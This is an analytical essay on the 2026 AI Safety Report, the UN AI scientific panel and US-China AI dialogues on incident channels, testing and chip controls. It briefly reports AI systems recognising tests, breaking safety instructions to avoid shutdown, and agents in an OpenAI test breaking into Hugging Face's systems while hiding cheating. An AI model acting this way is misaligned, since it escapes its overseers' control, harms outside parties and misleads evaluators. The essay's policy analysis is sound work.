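The two assessments came out five months apart and discuss many of the same dangers, with different emphasis.

| Subject | Safety Report, February 2026 | UN panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Current systems lack the necessary abilities, and experts disagree about the likelihood | Reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems don't exist yet, and the risk grows as agents gain freedom |
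| Misuse | Developers couldn't rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons | AI is lowering the expertise such weapons require, but the extent of the risk is poorly understood |
| Inequality between countries | More than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably under 10 per cent in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America | The United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the largest AI clusters and China 15 per cent |

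The UN panel sounds more alarmed about loss of control than Bengio and colleagues, but the two positions are compatible. Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems at the end of 2025 were not capable enough to escape human control. The panel mostly assessed safeguards, and found that nobody has developed any that will contain much more capable systems.

Some of the panel's claims are worded more strongly than its evidence supports. One statement that methods of control remain underdeveloped cites a 2015 paper by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about extreme risk. That paper helped to define the problem, but it predates today's language models, so it can't show how well current methods work. The panel has much better evidence that models recognise when they are being tested, for which it cites experiments from 2025.

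The resolution that created the panel excludes military uses of AI, so arms control negotiators cannot rely on the panel for agreed science on military AI. The panel can discuss misuse by a terrorist who makes a virus with a model's help, but not by a state that does the same for its army. Bengio and colleagues do report that groups associated with states use AI tools in cyber operations.

The reports differ most on inequality, which is a side issue in the Safety Report and one of the main subjects of the UN report. The panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, take no part in the major discussions on governing AI. That is about three-fifths of the UN's members.

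The panel also gives reasons to treat inequality as a safety problem. Models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data. In Tigrinya, which millions of people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, machine translation turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Safeguards designed for English-speaking users may also miss mobile payment scams in East Africa. Ethiopia's government could want better safeguards for these reasons even if it had no view on whether AI might cause human extinction.

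Because the panel covers so many topics, it gives loss of control only a few paragraphs, among findings on maths tutoring in Türkiye, crop forecasts and the market for computer chips. Pouget and colleagues had warned in 2024 that a UN report written purely by scientists might dilute the material on risk. The panel didn't soften its language, and writes that the gap between AI's abilities and the means of managing them "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". But its report gives officials little guidance on what an agreement on loss of control should contain.

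Wording that all 40 members of the UN's scientific panel can accept may still carry a bias that none of them intended. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the panel's definition of AI describes machines that perceive, learn and act but leaves out the people who design and train them. He fears that governments will copy the definition and lose sight of who is responsible. His criticism seems fair for the definition but less so for the whole report, which also states that private companies make many of the decisions about safeguards and release. Salvaggio also quotes a passage in which the panel attributes harm mainly to design and deployment.

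### Evidence that goes out of date

Both groups face the problem that AI changes faster than they can write about it. The UN panel cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks would become roughly three to eight times as long in a year.

The evidence in a yearly report is more than a year old by the time the next edition appears, because evidence collection ends before publication. The 2026 Safety Report used evidence up to December 2025. If the next edition came out in February 2027, governments would by then be relying on evidence 14 months old, and the tasks AI could complete would be about 4 to 11 times longer than those the report had assessed. A five-year cycle like the IPCC's would be far too slow, because even at the slower rate, the tasks would become almost 400 times longer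 in that time if the trend lasted.

An explanation of why tests are unreliable, or of how a safeguard fails, can stay useful for years after the scores published with it are obsolete. Officials may remember the scores instead of the explanation.

Both groups have started to publish shorter reports between their main ones. Bengio's team issues Key Updates, and the UN panel can write briefs on urgent subjects. The panel published its first brief on 21 September 2026, about the AI agents that had broken into Hugging Face's systems during an OpenAI test. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some hid their attempts to cheat in the test. METR had reported the same figures in August, so the panel was probably relying on other people's investigations, as is normal for such assessments.

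The panel's July summary described AI systems that, "in laboratory settings", broke safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. Less than three months later, Bengio said that the conditions for loss of control (a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it) had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The brief reached governments about two months after the break-in ended, which is fast for an international body but too late for anyone who had to decide in July whether similar tests should continue.

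Writing an assessment quickly makes it tempting to overstate the findings. At the event where they discussed the brief, several panel members criticised apocalyptic language about AI. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* reports that Bengio distinguished what scientists know from what they can only "plausibly" extrapolate, on which they still disagree. Yet the panel claimed in the brief that the traditional model of safeguarding was "unravelling". One serious incident supports the claim that some safeguards failed badly, but it is weaker evidence that the whole approach has failed.

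### Evidence that companies keep

Most of the best evidence about advanced AI is inside the companies that build it, whereas ozone scientists could measure the air in the Antarctic ozone hole without DuPont's permission. According to the panel, 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025 came from the private sector, and government experts mostly receive only the test results that developers choose to share. The panel concludes that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

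The most striking example of AI's power in cybersecurity in the panel's own report is Anthropic's Mythos model, which found a flaw that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The report's sources for this include Anthropic's announcement and an article by engineers at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Outsiders can check that a flaw is real once it is published, but they can't easily check how many attempts the model needed or what else it found.

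The Safety Report has a similar weakness. Pouget and colleagues noted that the interim version relied entirely on published sources and had no way to use secret or proprietary data. Company reviewers can correct mistakes in a draft, but they can also withhold results that would embarrass their employers.

Closer ties with companies would improve the evidence but might make the assessments less legitimate. Joelle Barral, a member of the UN panel, is an executive at Google DeepMind. She presumably knows things about advanced systems that most professors don't, but critics could say that the industry is helping to assess itself. The panel prefers independent testing, like that done for medicines and aircraft. This would let scientists learn more about the systems without relying on companies' goodwill, but governments would have to require companies to provide access. Some regulation may therefore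 be needed before the assessments can give regulators good evidence.

### One body or two

Pouget and colleagues argued for two bodies because no single one could be fast, independent, broad and politically acceptable all at once. In their plan, the UN would run a slow, wide-ranging process on the model of the IPCC, with governments closely involved in the writing. Independent scientists would write a separate annual report on the risks of the most advanced systems, and the two groups would share some advisers or staff. (Two of the paper's 24 authors, Scott Singer and Kwan Yee Ng, later helped to write the 2026 Safety Report.)

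Governments created two bodies but didn't follow this plan. The UN panel is itself a group of independent scientists who publish every year, and governments don't approve its text. The two assessments now cover different parts of the subject, but neither gets officials to agree on the findings during the writing, which Pouget and colleagues thought was the most valuable job for the UN. The case for separate bodies is therefore weaker than it was under the plan.

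There is also a reasonable case for a single body. With two reports, a government that dislikes one can quote the other. Small countries may have only one or two officials who can follow the science of AI, and those officials now have two sets of drafts and meetings. The division of subjects could also become permanent, so that rich countries read about loss of control and poor countries about access. Robert Watson and others also concluded from the experience with ozone that there should be a single assessment.

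A second body does provide some insurance. The American government has withdrawn its support from one assessment and voted against the other, and a future administration might find it easier to rejoin one than both. Two groups that reached the same conclusion separately would also be more convincing than one.

The Safety Report and the UN panel aren't very independent of each other. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. At least two other panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the Safety Report. The UN panel also cites the Safety Report repeatedly, including for its central idea of an "evidence dilemma", in which officials must either act before the evidence is good or wait until it may be too late. If both groups warn about loss of control, that is stronger evidence than a warning from one of them,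 but clearly weaker than warnings from two independent groups.

Sharing people has advantages, as Pouget and colleagues recognised. It helps the groups avoid contradicting each other by accident or doing the same work twice. Sharing Bengio, the most prominent person, is riskier because he also helped found the IDAIS meetings and has signed several calls for strict limits on AI. Anyone who persuades officials that he is an advocate damages both assessments. The 39 other members of the UN panel reduce this problem, especially if they sometimes visibly disagree with him. Having a different chair for one of the two assessments would reduce it more.

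### Whether governments use the assessments

A law, budget or negotiating position that cited one of the reports would be good evidence of that report's influence, especially if officials had planned something else before reading it.

Publicity is much weaker evidence. For example, an Australian government web page presents Bengio and colleagues' report and names the Australian who sat on the advisory panel. The page shows that the government wants people to know about the report, but not that any department changed its plans in response.

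China has responded favorably to the UN panel, at least in public. *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted Bengio's warning that science can't guarantee AI won't cause catastrophic harm. Xinhua would probably not have featured his words so prominently if the leadership objected to them. But praising a UN panel that Washington opposes is also an easy diplomatic gesture for Beijing, and it doesn't oblige any Chinese company to do anything.

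The closest thing to a government response came on 21 September, the day the panel's brief appeared. Twenty-two countries, led by Finland's president and Norway's prime minister, declared that AI must remain under human control and suggested that the world needs an independent supervisory body. Guterres drew attention to a call for an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses a capability threshold, much as the IDAIS scientists had proposed in Venice. The 22 governments must have agreed on most of their text before the brief appeared, so it can't have been the main cause. The July report may have influenced them, but so may the break-ins, which had been in the news all summer.

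## Unofficial dialogue between American and Chinese experts

The American government has backed away from both international assessments of AI, so they have become a poor way for its officials to learn what China's advisers believe. Experts from the two countries also meet directly in Track II dialogues, the unofficial format that the Pugwash scientists used. (Official diplomacy is Track I. If serving officials join in as private individuals, people often call the talks Track 1.5.)

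### How Track II talks work

An institution in each country usually picks a small delegation. A delegation for talks about AI might include computer scientists, retired generals, former diplomats and people from AI companies. The delegations often meet under the Chatham House Rule, which allows participants to repeat what they heard but not to reveal who said it. A retired general can then admit that his country has no answer to some problem, or suggest a concession that his government hasn't approved. If the other side reacts badly, the government can truthfully say that it never made the suggestion.

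Participants pass on what they learn to officials informally, by briefing former colleagues, sending memos and sometimes returning to government themselves. Officials can also use participants to pass on a message. In November 2026, representatives of American political parties, strategists and business people went to Beijing for a dialogue with Chinese counterparts. According to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026), Foreign Minister Wang Yi met them and called for more cooperation on AI. Wang is one of China's most senior officials, but he was repeating existing policy, so the meeting isn't evidence that the visitors influenced it.

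One of the oldest Track II dialogues on AI, between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, has run since October 2019. It deals with AI and national security, and its participants have worked on a shared glossary of AI terms. Fu Ying, who heads the Tsinghua centre, is a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Ryan Hass, who had worked on China policy at the White House, and Colin Kahl, who had run defence policy at the Pentagon, wrote for Brookings in 2024 about preparing for official AI talks. People with this experience know which officials to contact. In similar talks involving AI companies, staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023.

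Xiao Qian, the deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet directly. Xiao wants more meetings online or in third countries, where researchers can disagree openly without worrying that it will make travel harder or cause political trouble for their employers. This seems right, because participants who fear those consequences will just repeat their government's public position, which the other side already knows.

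Confidentiality also makes these dialogues hard to evaluate. Outsiders rarely see the memos. Participants know the most about a dialogue's influence, but they want it to have mattered.

### What the two governments have agreed

Official talks have been much rarer than unofficial ones.

| Date | Place | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Geneva | Officials exchanged views on AI risks but announced no agreement |
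| November 2024 | Lima | Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Beijing | Trump and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI |
| September 2026 | New York and Washington | The two sides held a first session and agreed on a channel for AI incidents |
| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen | Trump and Xi agreed to keep people involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Bessent |
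| 27 November 2026 | Not announced | Date set for the next session |

In Geneva, the Americans complained about China's misuse of AI and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. The Lima statement was more substantial, but the United States gave up little by making it, because it had already made a similar commitment in 2022. After Geneva, more than two years passed without another official AI dialogue, which Xiao calls remarkable given how fast the technology was developing.

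The dialogue that began in September 2026 is part of the trade talks. Bessent met China's vice premier He Lifeng on 20 September, and The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026) reports that they discussed trade and AI. China's Commerce Ministry (2026), in *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果* ("A Commerce Ministry official explains the results of the eighth round of US-China trade talks"), lists AI seventh among ten results, after tariffs, coal, farm products and financial services. The ministry names He and Bessent as the heads of the AI dialogue and puts it under the existing trade mechanism. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) instead presents it as a result of Xi's state visit, which makes it sound more like a decision about security.

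The two sides then had about two months to prepare the next session. On 10 November Bessent described the new dialogue in a speech, and the same day Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the talks were still "a work in progress". Prokerala's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026) quotes him saying that discussions had taken place "at a technical level" and that there was nothing to announce. The two statements are compatible, since a government can set up a forum before the forum produces anything, but they suggest that the preparations hadn't got far.

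According to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) ("US-China AI dialogue takes the stage"), both governments confirmed 27 November as the date for the dialogue. It is unclear whether the session took place and, if so, what it produced. An incident channel that both governments described in detail would be a real step beyond September's announcement, but another statement that they had exchanged views would not.

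The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen is also vague. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes the Treasury secretary as saying that "no major military operation" should begin without a person involved. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* ("An algorithm must not decide on life and death") asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. A commander who approved a thousand targets at once would comply under the first reading but not the second.

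China's public account doesn't mention military limits. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes that account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control".

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that there is still a lack of concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or prolong a war. In Track II groups, former officers from both countries could work through such scenarios without committing either government, and identify which decisions people most need to make themselves.

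### How Chinese scientists gained influence at home

The Chinese scientists who take part in international talks have also had to persuade their own government to give them a role. The best account of how they did so is Singer and colleagues' study of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language articles and party documents.

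Some Chinese technical experts were already worried about catastrophic risks in the late 2010s. In 2021 an advisory body to the science ministry, chaired by Xue Lan of Tsinghua, published ethical norms for AI, including a call to keep it under human control at all times. But regulators worried mainly about politically sensitive content, and after the COVID-19 lockdowns they wanted AI to help the economy grow.

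Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. This gave Chinese experts who were worried about AI risk an opportunity to press their case, and some wanted China to have an institute too. At a conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically when the US-based physicist Max Tegmark raised the subject. A month later the Communist Party leadership adopted the goal of creating an AI safety supervision system, without saying which risks it meant. Several groups then seemed to compete to become China's institute, and people set up websites claiming to represent one.

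CnAISDA, which launched at the Paris summit in February 2025, is a network of existing institutions, so the government didn't have to choose between them. Its members include Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry, and its listed address and phone number are at Tsinghua. It represents China abroad and advises the government, but in 2025 Singer and colleagues saw few signs that it would test AI models itself, as its British and American counterparts do.

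So the scientists gained a recognised position but no power over Chinese companies. Singer and colleagues think the government supported CnAISDA mainly to take part in international discussions. Andrew Yao, one of the network's most prominent figures, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". A government can find it useful to have someone like Yao at foreign meetings even if it does not share his fears.

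There is some evidence that these experts have also influenced China's leaders. Singer and colleagues point to a speech by Xi that seemed to reflect the experts' thinking. Xiao reports that in July 2026, Xi devoted one of the four parts of a speech to AI safety and asked countries to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Xue's advisory body had written almost exactly the same thing five years earlier.

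But shared phrases are weak evidence. Xi also wanted AI to be "secure and controllable", an idea Fu Ying had included in a set of AI principles in 2019, but Chinese officials had already used that phrase about computer equipment several years earlier. As a Communist Party leader, Xi also has his own reasons to want control, and may be thinking of what chatbots say about the party.

### Whether the experts caused the official talks

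By September 2026, the Brookings and Tsinghua experts had been discussing AI for almost seven years. In that time, their governments held one official dialogue, let it lapse for two years, and then started another. Experts met throughout, so their meetings alone can't explain why the governments changed course in 2026. But the experts could have supplied ideas that the governments used once they had other reasons to talk.

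Anthropic's Mythos model is one possible reason. It found serious flaws in widely used software and became public in the spring of 2026, shortly before Trump went to Beijing. A model like that might persuade an official who had ignored a decade of warnings. Xiao notes that the Trump administration issued an executive order and a memorandum on AI security that June, so the subject had clearly become important in Washington. But both came after the Beijing summit, so they don't show what Trump's advisers were thinking when they prepared for it.

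OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, two months after Trump and Xi had agreed to start a dialogue, so the attack can't have prompted the talks. It more plausibly led to the incident channel. In early September, Xiao cited the attack as a reason for better communication between the two countries, and the governments announced the channel three weeks later. If they had already discussed the channel in May, though, the attack may only have made it more urgent.

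The leaders' trade agenda best explains the form of the dialogue. Trade negotiators lead it, they held its first session during a round of trade talks, and they needed results to announce at the summit. The dialogue let each president claim an achievement while giving up almost nothing. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes Bessent saying the dialogue began "at President Trump's direction", although a cabinet member would probably say that even if it had begun for another reason.

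Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that confidence in America's lead in AI also gives Trump more freedom to approve discussions. Chan thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

Trade probably explains why a dialogue started in 2026, and the break-ins help explain why it included an incident channel. The experts most plausibly influenced what the dialogue covered. Bessent wanted to exchange methods for testing models before release, which scientists from both countries had discussed for years. But testing is also an obvious subject for AI safety talks, and American officials could have got the idea from their own AI institute.

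The negotiators may also have made little use of the experts' work. Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US-China AI dialogue in November will discuss") reproduces a commentary from Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster. The commentary reports conversations with leading Track II participants and with people involved in the Chinese negotiations. Those involved in the negotiations said that time had been very short in September, so the two governments had left specific problems for November. If the negotiators had had detailed proposals from Track II, they could have adopted some of them quickly, though they may have had such proposals and disliked them.

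Briefing papers from before the Beijing summit would settle much of the question of whether unofficial dialogue influenced the official talks, especially if they showed who first suggested a dialogue and why. Early drafts of the September text would show whether the incident channel predated the attack on Hugging Face. Dated Track II memos would also help if unusual wording in them later appeared in a government draft. The most convincing testimony would come from officials who had opposed talks and could explain why they changed their minds. Testimony from Track II participants would be worth less, although Xiao is slightly more credible for claiming no credit for the May agreement in the essay and blaming politics for the slow progress.

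### Disputes over chips and copied models

While American officials were preparing to discuss AI safety, the US Commerce Department was trying to slow down Chinese AI. On 16 November it tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. According to Head Topics' *US Chip Curbs and Distillation Crackdown Slow Chinese AI Models*, the rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

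The same article says that the rule could delay the Chinese developer Z.ai's next large model until 2027. It also says that Moonshot AI, which rents much of its computing power abroad, expects to need a year or more between major models instead of six months. These claims come from unnamed sources, and both companies might benefit from blaming American rules for their delays.

American companies also accuse Chinese ones of distillation, or training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Anthropic reported almost 200 million exchanges with its models that it linked to suspected distillation. Moonshot denies that it built its Kimi K3 model this way. Bessent has suggested sanctions against Chinese AI companies, and China's Commerce Ministry called such proposals a double standard.

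Each government also describes the other's AI as a security threat. Bessent said that keeping America's lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A Chinese government database listed an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and the Chinese company Alibaba stopped its staff from using the model. News' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman warned in December against a "technological iron curtain". China has itself proposed export controls on AI tools capable of hacking.

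Xiao had suggested that governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. But on 25 November, two days before the planned session, Washington announced a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Chinese negotiators would find it hard to defend a safety agreement at home if the United States had just restricted Chinese companies, though American officials may see Xiao's suggestion as a demand for concessions before China will even attend.

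### Why warnings sound like strategy

Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay made this problem worse by pairing a slowdown with chip controls. Amodei may sincerely believe that democracies need a lead to slow down safely. But to Beijing, a slowdown that preserves America's lead looks like containment, because China would have to accept second place as well as slower progress.

The essay disappointed some Chinese safety experts because they had been telling their colleagues that American concern about AI was genuine. Critics could now quote a leading American to show that this concern came with a desire to contain China. Chinese officials could believe the danger is real and still reject such a proposal if they thought the Americans would use it to stay ahead.

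Trump has given Chinese officials another reason to doubt American scientists' warnings about AI. He calls AI "almost completely good", with "some bad elements", and opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Chinese officials may well ask why they should believe the scientists if the American president doesn't. Trump's position also makes it risky for American negotiators to agree to anything that looks like an international rule.

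American officials have similar suspicions about China. A Chinese call for cooperation on safety can sound to them like an attempt to get chip controls removed, and Chinese officials often raise both subjects together. Rubio said the Chinese system would always act in its own interest. He is presumably right, but the same is true of the American system. An agreement that serves both countries' interests is more likely to last than one that depends on goodwill.

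This suspicion makes it harder to recognise when experts share a belief. An American scientist who wants chip controls and a Chinese scientist who wants them lifted could agree completely about how an AI agent might escape, but their governments would probably notice the disagreement over chips first.

### Where Chinese experts want to start

Xiao would begin with misuse by criminals and terrorists, as the IDAIS scientists did in London. The two countries could agree on kinds of critical infrastructure to protect from AI-enabled cyberattacks and draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable activities. They could also work together against biological misuse, fraud and deepfakes.

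The United States and China would find it hard to agree on a list of hospitals and power stations that nobody may attack, because it would limit what their own intelligence services and armies could do. Each country accuses the other's government, as well as criminals, of cyberattacks. Applying the ban only to non-state groups would make an agreement easier to sign but would leave out the attackers who worry each government most.

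To address faults in AI systems themselves, Xiao proposes a joint technical group that would meet regularly to compare testing methods, incident reports and release practices. Xiao also thinks AI's effects on children, jobs and education may be the least politically sensitive subjects, so discussing them might be a good way to show goodwill. Successful talks on those subjects would be only weak evidence that the governments could agree on extreme risk.

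In the essay, Xiao also worries about an "expertise-authority gap". Companies, universities and safety groups have most of the knowledge about advanced AI, but governments make the decisions in a crisis. Xiao would therefore start with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies and build a more formal system later.

The attack on Hugging Face shows why the contacts would need good links to companies. OpenAI says it found out on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, four days after Hugging Face made it public. If the victim had been a Chinese power company, an official in Washington couldn't have warned Beijing in time, because OpenAI didn't yet know it was responsible. The official could still have called later to explain that the attack was an accident, but Christopher LaRoche points out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that it is unclear how either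 government would convince the other of this.

Xiao draws a more hopeful lesson from the same incident, because an open Chinese model from Z.ai reportedly helped to contain it. This is an example of Chinese technology helping an American company, but it is a weak precedent for cooperation between governments because anyone can download an open model without asking its developer for help.

Liu Chong, another Chinese expert, would have the two governments agree on terms for risk before trying to draw red lines. Suppose they promised to report every "loss of control", but China counted any agent that broke out of a test, while the United States counted only systems that nobody could stop. China would then expect a report about the Hugging Face incident, and the United States would see no reason to make one. Each could accuse the other of acting in bad faith.

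Yuyuan Tantian expected participants in the November talks to begin by defining major risks and serious loss of control. They would then decide, in roughly this order, which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen if a government failed to report one. The glossary from the Brookings and Tsinghua talks could save them some time, but governments that don't want to decide anything could still spend years on definitions.

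In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What the US-China AI dialogue should discuss next"), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) suggests that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices would be a step in that direction, but sharing methods is voluntary. Duties for developers would require laws in both countries, and Trump would have to accept the kind of rule he says he opposes.

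### How the talks meet the five conditions

The experts' agreement on what causes AI incidents and how to respond is strong enough to support a channel for communicating about them. Experts can disagree about how likely extinction is and still recognize that a runaway agent in a foreign power grid could look like an attack, and that a prompt explanation might help. They agree much less about how to prevent loss of control by more capable systems, so talks on that problem have little expert agreement to build on.

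Chinese scientists' access to officials has improved because CnAISDA gives them a recognised channel. Access in the United States is harder to judge. Many American Track II participants have worked in diplomacy and defence, but the Treasury now leads the official dialogue, so their best contacts may be in other departments. The simplest fix would be a technical group under Bessent and He that includes scientists from both countries.

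An incident channel has few drawbacks, except that a report may reveal details of a country's best systems. American officials who are trying to preserve a lead will want to share as little as possible about theirs. The same worry applies to joint testing, because the other side may learn how to carry out cyberattacks from a test of whether a model helps with them.

Neither government could easily verify that the other was reporting everything, but a warning is useful to the country that receives it even if the sender withholds others. Each government could also use public reports of break-ins to find some that the other had not disclosed. Nothing announced so far would let either government inspect the other's data centres or confirm that the other had stopped a training run.

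The American and Chinese governments used the opportunity created by the break-ins of 2026 to agree on a channel for discussing AI. They may not have long to develop it. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and the trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027. Because the AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, a tariff dispute could end it even if both governments still wanted to discuss AI.
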